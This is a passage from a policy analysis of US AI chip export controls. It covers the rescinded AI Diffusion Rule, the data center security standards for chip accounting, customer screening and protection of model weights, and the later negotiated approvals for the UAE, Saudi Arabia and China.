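Another worry was that customers who couldn't get enough American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose sales would then pay for developing better chips. The rule partly addressed this by requiring companies seeking VEU status to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or the D:5 countries. The largest buyers would therefore have had to choose between the program and Huawei. Unapproved buyers faced no such condition, though they were the most likely to run out of American chips. How many would have switched depended on how many good chips Chinese companies could spare for export, which US controls on chipmaking equipment were meant to limit. The problem would have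 become more serious as Chinese production grew.

The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set export and security terms for the world's AI market. The United States could attempt this in 2025 because American companies led in AI chips. Such a policy works only while buyers lack a good alternative, and it gives them a reason to look for one.

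### The decision not to enforce it

Some lawyers expected the rule's approach to survive the change of president. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), published at the end of January, said the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials and advised companies to prepare.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement later. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. He called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive," but said the new administration would still keep AI technology from adversaries while sharing it with trusted countries. The bureau also issued guidance that day on topics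 including the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that the announcement did not change the regulations. In the summer of 2025, for example, they still contained a license requirement and a country allocation for Poland that BIS had promised not to enforce. In practice, exporters went back to applying for licenses for the 40 or so countries covered by the 2023 rule, and no company had to keep half its chips in the United States.

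## What security did an authorized data center have to prove?

An operator seeking VEU status had to convince the US government that it could guard against chips going missing in transit or after delivery, remote use of the chips by customers who couldn't legally buy them, and unauthorized copying of AI model weights stored in the data center. These dangers require different safeguards. Guards can stop someone from driving away with servers, but catching a foreign customer who signs up under a false company name requires customer checks, and keeping hackers from copying weights requires cybersecurity.

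In October 2024 BIS mainly required applicants to describe their defenses. The January 2025 rule added minimum standards, which BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set out in 19 paragraphs. Most of the paragraphs applied to both Universal and National VEUs. Operators had until January 15, 2026 to comply with three of them, which covered baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. But BIS never enforced the rule, and no operator is known to have had to meet these standards.

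### Missing chips

Under the October rule, an applicant had to describe the physical security of every site that would hold controlled items, its policy on which employees could enter, and its plan for identifying, investigating and reporting incidents. The rule gave "around the clock monitoring" as an example of physical security but did not require it. It also did not require a plan for protecting chips on their way from the factory.

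The January rule made the operator responsible for chips in transit and set standards for the building:

| Condition | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| A shipment security plan, with vetted carriers, a continuous record of who held the chips, and an inventory on arrival | Whether the maker's serial numbers match the delivery records and the chips in the racks |
| A report to BIS of any theft, loss or tampering "within 30 days" | Whether gaps in the delivery records match the reports |
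| "No windows permitted in server core areas" | The building itself |
| A roving guard patrol at all hours, or a perimeter intrusion detection system, "with a 15-minute response time" | How long guards take to respond to an unannounced alarm |
| Compliance with three sections of the Defense Department's construction criteria for rooms that hold intelligence secrets | Whether the building matches those sections |
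| A count of chips by facility, due each February 1 and August 1 | A sample of the servers |
| For Universal VEUs, 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries | Whether chips have moved between one count and the next |
| "Verifiable" procedures for disposing of old chips | Disposal records for chips that have left the inventory |

BIS also added two physical controls from the catalog of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. One requires guards at entrances around the clock, and the other requires testers to try to get past the building's physical defenses.

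An auditor wouldn't have needed to count every chip. Suppose an operator had 12,500 servers with eight H100s each and secretly sold 1 percent of them, or 1,000 chips. The chance that a random sample of 300 servers would include at least one missing server is about:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

This works only if the auditor chooses the sample and checks the chips as well as the server labels. Even so, it would have been fairly cheap and much more informative than the operator's own report.

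The wording of the reporting duty was less reliable. The paragraph begins by requiring "a complete facility-specific chip accounting," but the part on chips installed at each facility excludes every country except the United States and its 18 closest partners. Read literally, the text required an Emirati operator to report its total computing power but not the number of chips in each building in Abu Dhabi. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the risk of diversion was the main reason for treating those countries differently.

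Operators also needed procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips," a danger that comes mainly from governments. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, listed armed break-ins and military takeovers among the ways to steal AI models. Private guards can't hold off the army of the country they work in. An operator could perhaps have found a way to make its chips unusable, but BIS didn't say whether it expected this. An agreement with the host government was probably better protection.

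### Forbidden customers

Under the October rule, BIS could have learned about forbidden customers from the applicant's customer list and from its account of its ties to governments, militaries and listed organizations. The applicant also had to supply:

- a plan for logging and monitoring activity
- for cloud companies, their standard configuration and their process for identifying customers and managing their access
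- a "technology control plan," which contained the estimate of computing power for each end use
- a program for training staff in export controls

BIS wrote in the rule's Federal Register introduction that the account of ties should also cover organizations on several Treasury and State Department sanctions lists, but it left these lists out of the regulation itself.

The technology control plan may have been the most useful of these documents, because an auditor could have compared it with the operator's bills. Suppose a hospital group said it needed 200 H100s to analyze scans, but its account had used 5,000 of them for three months. The auditor could have noticed the difference without seeing any patient data, and would have had good reason to ask who was using the account.

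Customers' bills could also have helped enforce the January rule's ban on training the most advanced models outside the listed countries without permission. A model came under the ban at 10^26 training operations, which take roughly 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, or almost ten months on 10,000 H100s. A customer billed for far fewer hours could not have trained such a model at that data center, but could have spread the work over several providers.

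This test doesn't distinguish between training a model and running one, and the January rule restricted only training. An operator that rents out whole servers often can't see what its customers run on them, and many customers pay for that privacy. The operator would have had to rely on what customers told it or on technical signs, such as how much data the chips exchanged.

BIS also made operators responsible for keeping their chips from supporting three kinds of activity:

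- end uses that the EAR already restricted, such as work on weapons of mass destruction
- military and intelligence bodies from Macau or the D:5 countries
- human rights abuses, including censorship, unlawful surveillance and "abusive genetic collection"

The paragraphs on acceptable use did not generally prohibit an operator from renting chips to an ordinary Chinese company, such as an online retailer, that wanted to run a model or train a small one. BIS could have added such a ban when it approved an operator, but it didn't adopt a general limit on renting large amounts of computing power to companies from China and the other D:5 countries until November 2026.

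### Owners and business partners

BIS also looked for reasons an operator might want to help a forbidden customer. Under the January rule, an approved company had to be "free of ties" to the military and military-intelligence end users defined in the EAR. A joint research project counted as a tie. The company also had to tell the US government about any joint venture with a company based in Macau or a D:5 country.

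An Emirati or Indian operator had to follow the US rules on outbound investment, which restrict American investment in some Chinese chip and AI companies. In *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed advised companies seeking National VEU status to reassess their business with arms-embargoed countries and noted that they would have to apply the American "high probability" standard of knowledge.

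The rule on shareholders was very strict. A company had to report every ownership stake held by a company from Macau or a D:5 country. There was an exception for companies whose shares traded mainly in a listed country, but only for stakes under 1 percent or $1 million, "whichever is lower." For a company worth $100 billion, 1 percent is $1 billion, so the $1 million limit applied:

$1 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.001 percent

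Large public companies often don't know who owns such small stakes, because brokers and funds hold shares for their clients. An auditor could have checked the known shareholders but could hardly have confirmed that the list was complete.

BIS also required that no owner from these countries be able to control or influence the operator. It took the factors for judging this from the manual for defense contractors that handle classified information, and added others, such as the operator's financial health and counterintelligence concerns about its managers.

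Even when a data center has no foreign investors, different companies may own it, guard it and run its computers. An applicant that couldn't vouch for everything itself had to name the other companies involved, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could require written assurances from them.

### Stolen weights

BIS worried that even one leak would be hard to contain because model weights are so easy to copy. A thief who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards more easily and run the model cheaply. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand word fragments.

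The October rule required an applicant to submit a cybersecurity plan, a personnel security plan, an explanation of its network, and its policies on what employees could reach through that network. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that the cybersecurity plan should cover compliance with "relevant NIST standards," but the regulation itself lists only "Cybersecurity plan." The rule had no conditions specific to model weights.

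The January rule was much more specific. Every approved operator's data centers had to meet NIST 800-53, a large catalog of security controls, in line with FedRAMP High. The US government uses FedRAMP to approve cloud services for its agencies, and High, its strictest level, has about 400 controls. BIS added nine controls, which it identified by number. Two cover physical security, and the others cover matters such as limiting access by job role, restricting software, and running a security operations center.

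An outside assessor had to attest each year that the data center met these requirements. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. The operator apparently didn't need FedRAMP approval, which would have been hard to get for a Saudi company with no US agency as a customer.

The most advanced weights, those covered by the January export control, had to be on devices that no other organization used. The operator also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and limit how much data each one could send out. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in "six months or less," the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions or fine-tuning.

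For a model with a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each, the limit works out as follows:

1 trillion weights × 2 bytes = 2 trillion bytes

2 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

That is about one megabit per second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection. A popular chatbot sends out text faster than that, so its interface would have needed the extra protection. An auditor could have measured the rate at each known interface, but would have had a harder time finding one that the operator had overlooked.

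BIS also gave the highest security rating to "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training," although its limits on interfaces covered only weights. Techniques are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass them on in a short conversation. The study identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate set of five security levels.

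Companies from outside the listed countries could not store controlled weights anyway, so the conditions on weights mattered most for American and allied companies that wanted to keep their best models in places such as India or the Gulf. A developer that kept its weights in the United States and never applied for VEU status did not have to meet the conditions.

### Staff and equipment

Anyone with unescorted access to the data center had to pass a background check. The operator had to exclude people who had ever worked for the government, military or intelligence service of Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organization on the Entity List or a US sanctions list. Former employees of other companies based in those countries needed extra vetting.

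The check was based on a person's past employers, not their nationality. A Chinese citizen who had worked only in California could pass. Past jobs counted no matter how long ago or how junior they were. Lebanon is in D:5 and had compulsory military service until 2007, so a Lebanese engineer in Dubai who had served as a conscript in Lebanon would probably have failed.

The operator's vetting plan also had to cover people with access to the data center's computer systems, but having worked for certain employers disqualified people only from unescorted access to the data center. Read literally, the rule did not apply those exclusions to an administrator who accessed the systems from another city. It did require a general program to detect and manage insider threats.

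Suppliers could also build hidden access into a data center's equipment. In October, BIS required a plan to keep out "PRC-origin equipment" and Chinese vendors. Read literally, that would have barred a network switch that an American company had assembled in China. The January rule instead based its restriction on where the maker of a chip or networking device had its headquarters. It also required operators to end their dependence on equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission had listed as security threats, such as Huawei's telecommunications equipment.

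An auditor could have checked an equipment list against what was in the racks. This check would have found a Huawei switch, but not necessarily a hidden flaw in a switch from an approved supplier.

### Which attackers could these standards stop?

BIS did not specify which attackers an approved data center should be able to keep out. FedRAMP doesn't either, because it rates a system by how much harm a breach would cause. RAND's scale is a useful comparison because it sorts defenses by the attacker they are likely to stop.

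In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights and had experts help rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels (SLs), one for each class:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of their resources |
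|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

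A defense against an attack method generally belongs to the lowest security level whose corresponding attacker could plausibly use that method. Eight of the 38 attack methods are likely infeasible for the three weaker attacker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and what weaker attackers could do, and they agreed that insiders were a serious risk. They disagreed more about physical break-ins, supply chains, spies and the abilities of states. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes its benchmarks as preliminary.

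The January standards seem closest to SL3. They included an insider threat program and limits on interfaces, and RAND introduces similar limits at SL3. Some physical requirements came from rules for protecting intelligence secrets, but BIS adopted only three sections of those rules. It did not require operators to keep the computers that held model weights isolated from outside networks.

Two other documents that BIS made mandatory had more modest aims. One, a set of goals from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is a minimum standard for protecting critical infrastructure against common, known attacks. The other, the National Security Agency's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, is mainly for organizations that run AI systems someone else developed. Neither is a plan for stopping a determined state. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies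 can penetrate US critical infrastructure, and concludes that the security requirements and resources for critical infrastructure don't reliably keep foreign states out.

More recent work has concentrated on SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also builds on NIST 800-53 and on the standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. It treats most controls from existing high-security baselines as necessary for SL5 and adds others, some of which depart a good deal from current practice. It argues that work has to start now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, so it begins with requirements that take years to plan, such as those for buildings and hardware. If so, an operator couldn't have reached SL5 in the one year that BIS allowed for the January standards.

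*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies can't reach SL5 without government help. It says SL5 requires facilities at secure locations with no connection to outside networks. It also argues that companies will invest too little in security because they would pay for it while much of the benefit would go to society as a whole.

Commercial data centers are difficult to isolate because customers expect to use their models online at any time. A data center abroad is also within reach of the host country's intelligence services. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect model weights in countries whose intelligence services conduct cyber or physical operations at home. An assurance from such a government would be worth less because the government itself could be the attacker.

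Even perfect security at the data center would not protect copies of model weights stored elsewhere. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though this is likely to become less common.

The January standards fell short of SL5, but they would still have made theft harder for criminals and dishonest employees, and probably more expensive for states. But they were least likely to stop rival states, and BIS had justified the control on weights partly by the danger those states posed.

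### Paper plans and inspections

Critics can argue that an applicant could get a good security plan by hiring a good consultant, so the plan proves little about the applicant's security. The October regulation required many documents but no independent test of them. Under the January rule, an applicant needed either a "demonstrated track record" or a "credible plan" for meeting security standards, so it could qualify without a record of running a secure data center. A National VEU approved early in 2025 could have installed the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the end of that year, before the deadline for meeting the baseline standards.

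Supporters can answer that a written plan gives inspectors something to check. A false statement to BIS violates the EAR, so BIS could have penalized an operator that lied about its guards even if no chips were missing. The January rule also required operators to report their own failures to meet its conditions, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. An operator that broke the conditions could have lost its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could have denied it future licenses.

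A separate RAND study examined how regulators get companies to follow security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, among others. It found that such a system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. The January rule had clear requirements but uneven verification. The yearly outside assessment covered the baseline security controls but not the customer list or the chip count. BIS would have had to check those itself, and the rule set no schedule for inspections.

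Under FedRAMP, companies choose and pay their own assessors. If BIS had accepted the same arrangement, assessors would have had some reason to be lenient, although they could have lost their accreditation for approving bad security.

Revocation would have threatened an operator most while it was still growing. The ceiling for a National VEU was due to rise eightfold by 2027, and a company that lost its status would have had to compete with other buyers for the much smaller country allocation. Once the operator had all the chips it wanted, it would have had less to lose. BIS might also have hesitated to punish a company with close ties to a friendly government.

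On balance, inspections would have helped substantially in enforcing the plans against the loss of chips and somewhat against forbidden customers. They would have been less useful for detecting the theft of model weights. A stolen server leaves an empty space in a rack, and a forbidden customer leaves bills, even if they are in someone else's name, but copying weights leaves the original in place. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a data center could have passed its yearly assessment after a thief had already copied its best model.

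## What took the program's place in 2025 and 2026?

The largest AI chip shipments to the Gulf depended on terms that US officials negotiated with particular companies and governments, not on the Data Center VEU program. Microsoft's 2024 investment in an Emirati company was an early version of this approach. In 2025 the Trump administration made such deals its main policy for the region, and in July 2026 BIS wrote the results for the United Arab Emirates into the EAR.

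### Microsoft and G42

G42 is a state-run AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. According to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024), a House committee on China found that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 promised to remove Huawei hardware from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, although a fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees reportedly took over those stakes.

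In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also signed a security agreement with each other, despite its name, the "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". The US and Emirati governments advised on it but had no direct agreement with each other on transferring sensitive technology, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), which carried a Reuters interview with Smith.

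The agreement covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. The companies had not published the safeguards when Reuters spoke to Smith in May 2024, but Microsoft executives described some of them. G42 would have to find out who was using Microsoft's technology and keep Chinese firms from training AI systems on it. If G42 broke the terms, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would let it seize assets in many countries without relying on Emirati courts. Microsoft was also considering a "vault within a vault," a separate part of the data center for AI chips and model weights.

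These penalties could have been effective, since G42 had a lot to lose. But Microsoft would decide whether to impose them, and it had a commercial interest in staying on good terms with G42. The US government's own power over the deal came from export licenses.

BIS approved one of those licenses in September 2024, for a Microsoft-run data center in the UAE. Axios's unnamed sources said Microsoft had to keep out people from Country Group D:5 or on the Entity List, including anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. The license also banned using the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. BIS had attached these security conditions to a particular data center a month before it created Data Center VEU.

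Microsoft later disclosed that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. That is about 6,800 H100s by arithmetic speed. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in the form of GB300s, a much newer Nvidia product. By Nvidia's published speeds, that amounts to only about 5,000 to 7,500 GB300 processors, depending on the bit length used for the comparison.

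### The Gulf agreements of 2025

On May 15, 2025, two days after BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners, and that its computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). The two governments would also work together to check customers.

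In return, the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion of US technology. The agreement had a similar aim to the AI Diffusion Rule's 50 percent minimum for American companies, but the UAE would help pay for the data centers in the United States.

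The governments did not announce how many chips the UAE could buy. Sources told Reuters that the country might be allowed to buy 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year (KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). A source told The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that approved Emirati organizations would "have access to the chips they need."

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department gave the first official figure for how many chips G42 could buy. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said the department had authorized G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)." Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that each company could buy up to 35,000. The announcement coincided with the Saudi crown prince's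 visit to the United States.

By Nvidia's published figures, a GB300 processor has a TPP of about 60,000, so each company's approval came to:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed licenses for 790 million TPP in the UAE over three years, and an approved National VEU could have had about 1.58 billion TPP installed there at the end of 2025. G42's approval was well above both limits. It may have been twice as large as calculated here, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two of these processors, and the department did not say which it meant.

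The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements," so some details may still have been under discussion. According to Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the conditions included safeguards against diversion and unauthorized remote access, and that G42 had already put them in place.

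Xiao expected the first chips, mainly from Nvidia, Cerebras and AMD, to arrive in the first months of 2026. In May the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that a first batch had arrived and that the campus's first 200 megawatts would start operating "very soon" (Ata, *UAE receives first batch of next-generation US AI chips under strategic partnership*). Al Otaiba did not say how many chips were in the batch.

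Less is public about deliveries to Humain, and there is no known public count of the chips it has received. In October 2026 the company added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

### The UAE list of July 2026

In July 2026 BIS replaced individual licenses for much of the UAE's AI chip trade with a list of approved recipients. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on July 10. It moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, a group of US allies and partners.

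That move alone would have ended the license requirement for AI chips in practice, because BIS was not enforcing it for countries in A:5. BIS therefore kept the requirement specifically for the UAE, with exemptions for these recipients:

| Recipient | Who the exemption covers | End date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Includes the Ministry of Defense and armed forces, but not state-owned companies, contractors or grantees | None stated |
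| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI | The companies and their subsidiaries | None stated |
| G42 and Core42 | G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and the separately listed company Core42 | April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |

The ultimate consignee, meaning the company that finally receives the chips, and all end users must be on the list, but the purchaser and any middlemen don't have to be. A distributor in Singapore could therefore buy servers and send them to Core42 in Abu Dhabi without a license. If a bank in Dubai wanted the same servers for its own building, the supplier would need a license. The bank could probably rent computing power from Core42 instead, since the EAR define an end user as someone who receives the goods.

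The legal basis for the exemption differs by chip class. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, BIS rewrote the license requirement only for 3A090.b, a class of less powerful AI chips. BIS had not yet removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, in 3A090.a. For them, the exemption depends on the new list and on BIS's statement that it will not enforce the requirement against approved recipients.

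G42 and Core42 have 270 days to become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. The rule doesn't define a U.S. company. Setting up a Delaware parent company would be easy, but moving control of G42 out of Abu Dhabi would be a major change for a business chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. BIS wrote in its explanation that the companies must apply only if they fail to become American, but under the regulation their approval expires on April 6 "absent subsequent notice by BIS," so they might need BIS to act even if they meet the condition.

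BIS also said it intended to favor license applications involving MGX, an Emirati AI investment company. BIS did not add MGX to the list, so suppliers still need licenses to send it chips.

### How a company gets on the list

A company operating in the UAE can ask to join by submitting an advisory opinion request, the same form that Data Center VEU applicants used. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days after receiving the request to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company the decision and, if it is approved, to start adding it to the list. BIS can approve the company for AI chips, for a broader license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, or both.

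The Strategic Trade Authorization covers many other sensitive goods, including some military items. For a data center, its most relevant use may be for security equipment such as thermal cameras. The eight American companies and the Emirati government can use it, but G42 and Core42 cannot.

The rule gives applicants little guidance on how to qualify. BIS decides case by case, based on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's "compliance capabilities and track record." The rule does not require a minimum level of cybersecurity or a customer list. BIS could still reject a company with good security and a clean record on foreign policy grounds, and the company would have no published standard to cite.

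A place on the list does not override the controls on end uses and end users in part 744 of the EAR. A supplier still needs a license if it knows that a listed company will use a shipment of chips for another country's nuclear weapons program or pass it to an organization on the Entity List. The listed company would also need a license to sell servers containing the chips to an unlisted company, even one next door.

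### A list of companies instead of a list of sites

BIS designed Data Center VEU to learn a great deal about each data center before and after chips arrived. The UAE rule asks for much less:

| | Data Center VEU, October 2024 | UAE list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS approves | An operator and its data center sites in an authorized country | A company, which can receive chips at any of its addresses in the UAE |
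| Published security conditions | Required security plans, with more conditions in letters to operators. BIS added minimum standards in January 2025 | None in the rule for license-free chips |
| Reporting | Twice a year on chips, computing use and customers | None stated for license-free chips |
| Inspection | Operators agreed in advance to on-site reviews | No consent to site visits required |
| Who bargains | The operator applied, its government gave assurances, and four US departments voted | Senior officials from both governments set the framework, and the Commerce Secretary decides on each company |

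The difference in what BIS approves affects every other difference below it in the table. Some entries on the original VEU list named individual buildings, but the address column for G42 and Core42 contains only "[RESERVED]." An exporter can use the two companies' approval to supply a new data center that US officials have never seen.

The same people bargain over both chips and investment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority, signed the 2025 document on chip exports and security, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. The UAE Embassy's *One Year After State Visit, Record Trade and Investment Flows* (2026) describes their meeting a year later to review investment between the two countries. The two sides can thus trade easier access to chips for investment, which a committee of export control officials could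 not do.

BIS may have other sources of information. It has an export control officer in the UAE, and a working group includes several US departments, the Emirati government and companies. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, as saying that G42 had taken "voluntary steps" to verify its users and track their work on its clusters. If the system works as Helberg described, it could help detect forbidden customers sooner than half-yearly reports would. But the system is voluntary, so G42 could presumably change it, and outsiders have no way to check it.

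The November 2025 license conditions probably no longer apply, because the EAR generally release buyers from license conditions once the goods no longer need a license. The July rule may therefore have ended G42's security and reporting duties eight months after the department announced them, unless BIS had put those duties into a separate agreement.

### H200s for China

For China, BIS put conditions on data centers into the ordinary licensing process. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to users in China and Macau. A chip can qualify if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been commercially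 available in the United States when BIS published the rule. By the manufacturers' published figures, three leading chips compare as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD's chip is so close to the TPP limit that BIS probably set the limit with it in mind.

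Several conditions protect American customers. The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay US orders or take factory capacity from them. Exports of each product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States, measured in TPP. For example, if Nvidia had delivered 800,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 400,000 to China. The rule doesn't limit how many chips could go to one data center.

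An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform no better than stated in the application. The tests must take place in the United States, and the new policy applies only to chips exported from there, so an H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial.

The other conditions resemble parts of the Data Center VEU application. The exporter has to give BIS:

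- a description of the recipient's physical security
- its procedures for checking customers and blocking remote access by forbidden users, such as military organizations
- a list of intended remote customers that are located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia or any of five other countries

If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter also has to verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would prevent a Chinese developer that trained a model on rented H200s from publishing the weights.

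The customer list is likely to be just as difficult. A typical Chinese cloud company has almost all its customers in China, so Nvidia would have to get most of its buyer's customer list and give it to the US government. A company building a data center only for its own models would find this requirement much easier to meet. The condition may therefore favor China's largest AI developers over its smaller cloud providers.

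BIS set no minimum standard for the recipient's security, although it mentioned "sufficient security procedures" in its summary of the rule. It also did not require the recipient to accept visits, saying only that it would confirm parts of the certification by "any methods it deems appropriate." Confirming them will be hard if Beijing refuses inspections, as it did for supercomputers in the 1990s. US officials can check the laboratory's results and Nvidia's American sales far more easily than what happens inside a data center in China.

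The rule also, oddly, treats Chinese companies' data centers more leniently in China than abroad. BIS will review an H200 application for a Chinese company's site in Shanghai case by case, but it still presumes denial for the same company's site in Malaysia. BIS doesn't explain why in the rule, but it may have wanted Chinese buyers to apply openly instead of acquiring chips through subsidiaries abroad. Even so, the site in Malaysia might be easier to inspect.

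### Is negotiation better than a general program?

Supporters of negotiated approval can argue first that it gives the US more leverage. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, reported that the White House valued the deal because it displaced Huawei at G42. The 2025 agreement added money for American data centers and closer alignment with US security rules. Under a general program, the US can require the same safeguards from every applicant, but it can't easily ask one government to finance data centers in Texas.

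Washington got some of these concessions before it approved any chips, when its bargaining position was strongest. Congress also deserves some of the credit, because G42 announced that it had cut ties with some Chinese organizations after an inquiry by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Microsoft got its September 2024 license about five months after announcing its investment in G42. But in July 2025, two months after the US-UAE framework, the Emirati ambassador told The National (2025) that officials were still working "to get chips moving." G42 was approved four months later, and its first reported delivery came about six months after that. A year from framework to delivery is slow compared with a routine license, though Data Center VEU isn't known to have produced any deliveries. The new list should be much faster for companies already on it, because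 their suppliers can ship at once.

Outsiders can't judge the security terms of these deals, which is the deals' main weakness. Two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, complained in July 2024 that Microsoft and G42 were moving ahead "without congressional consultation or clearly defined regulations in place," according to Verdict. In their letter, they called for a framework on when, how and with whom the United States should share chips and model weights. Smith had told Reuters that the work on the deal would probably lead to an approach that applied broadly and "not just to Microsoft and G42."

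BIS issued a broad framework in January 2025 but then declined to enforce it. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the later Gulf approvals as a regulatory precedent. Other countries will find that precedent hard to follow without knowing what G42 and Humain had to do. BIS showed with its January 2025 standards that it could publish minimum requirements without revealing guard schedules or network designs, which there may be good reasons to keep secret.

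Unequal treatment is a related problem. G42 and Humain received the same approvals in November 2025, but eight months later only G42 could get chips without a license. BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by the country's own export controls and partly by its investment in the United States and its help during Operation Epic Fury, a US military campaign in the Middle East. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, also linked the chips to Emirati help in the campaign. Governments often reward allies this way, but a Saudi data center can't earn the same treatment by improving its security. The UAE's help in a war is also weak evidence that G42 can detect a customer using a false name.

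The rule also treats American companies unequally. The list includes OpenAI and X.AI, for example, but not their competitor Anthropic. An unlisted company can apply and may be able to rent from a listed one in the meantime, but it starts at a disadvantage for which the rule contains no explanation.

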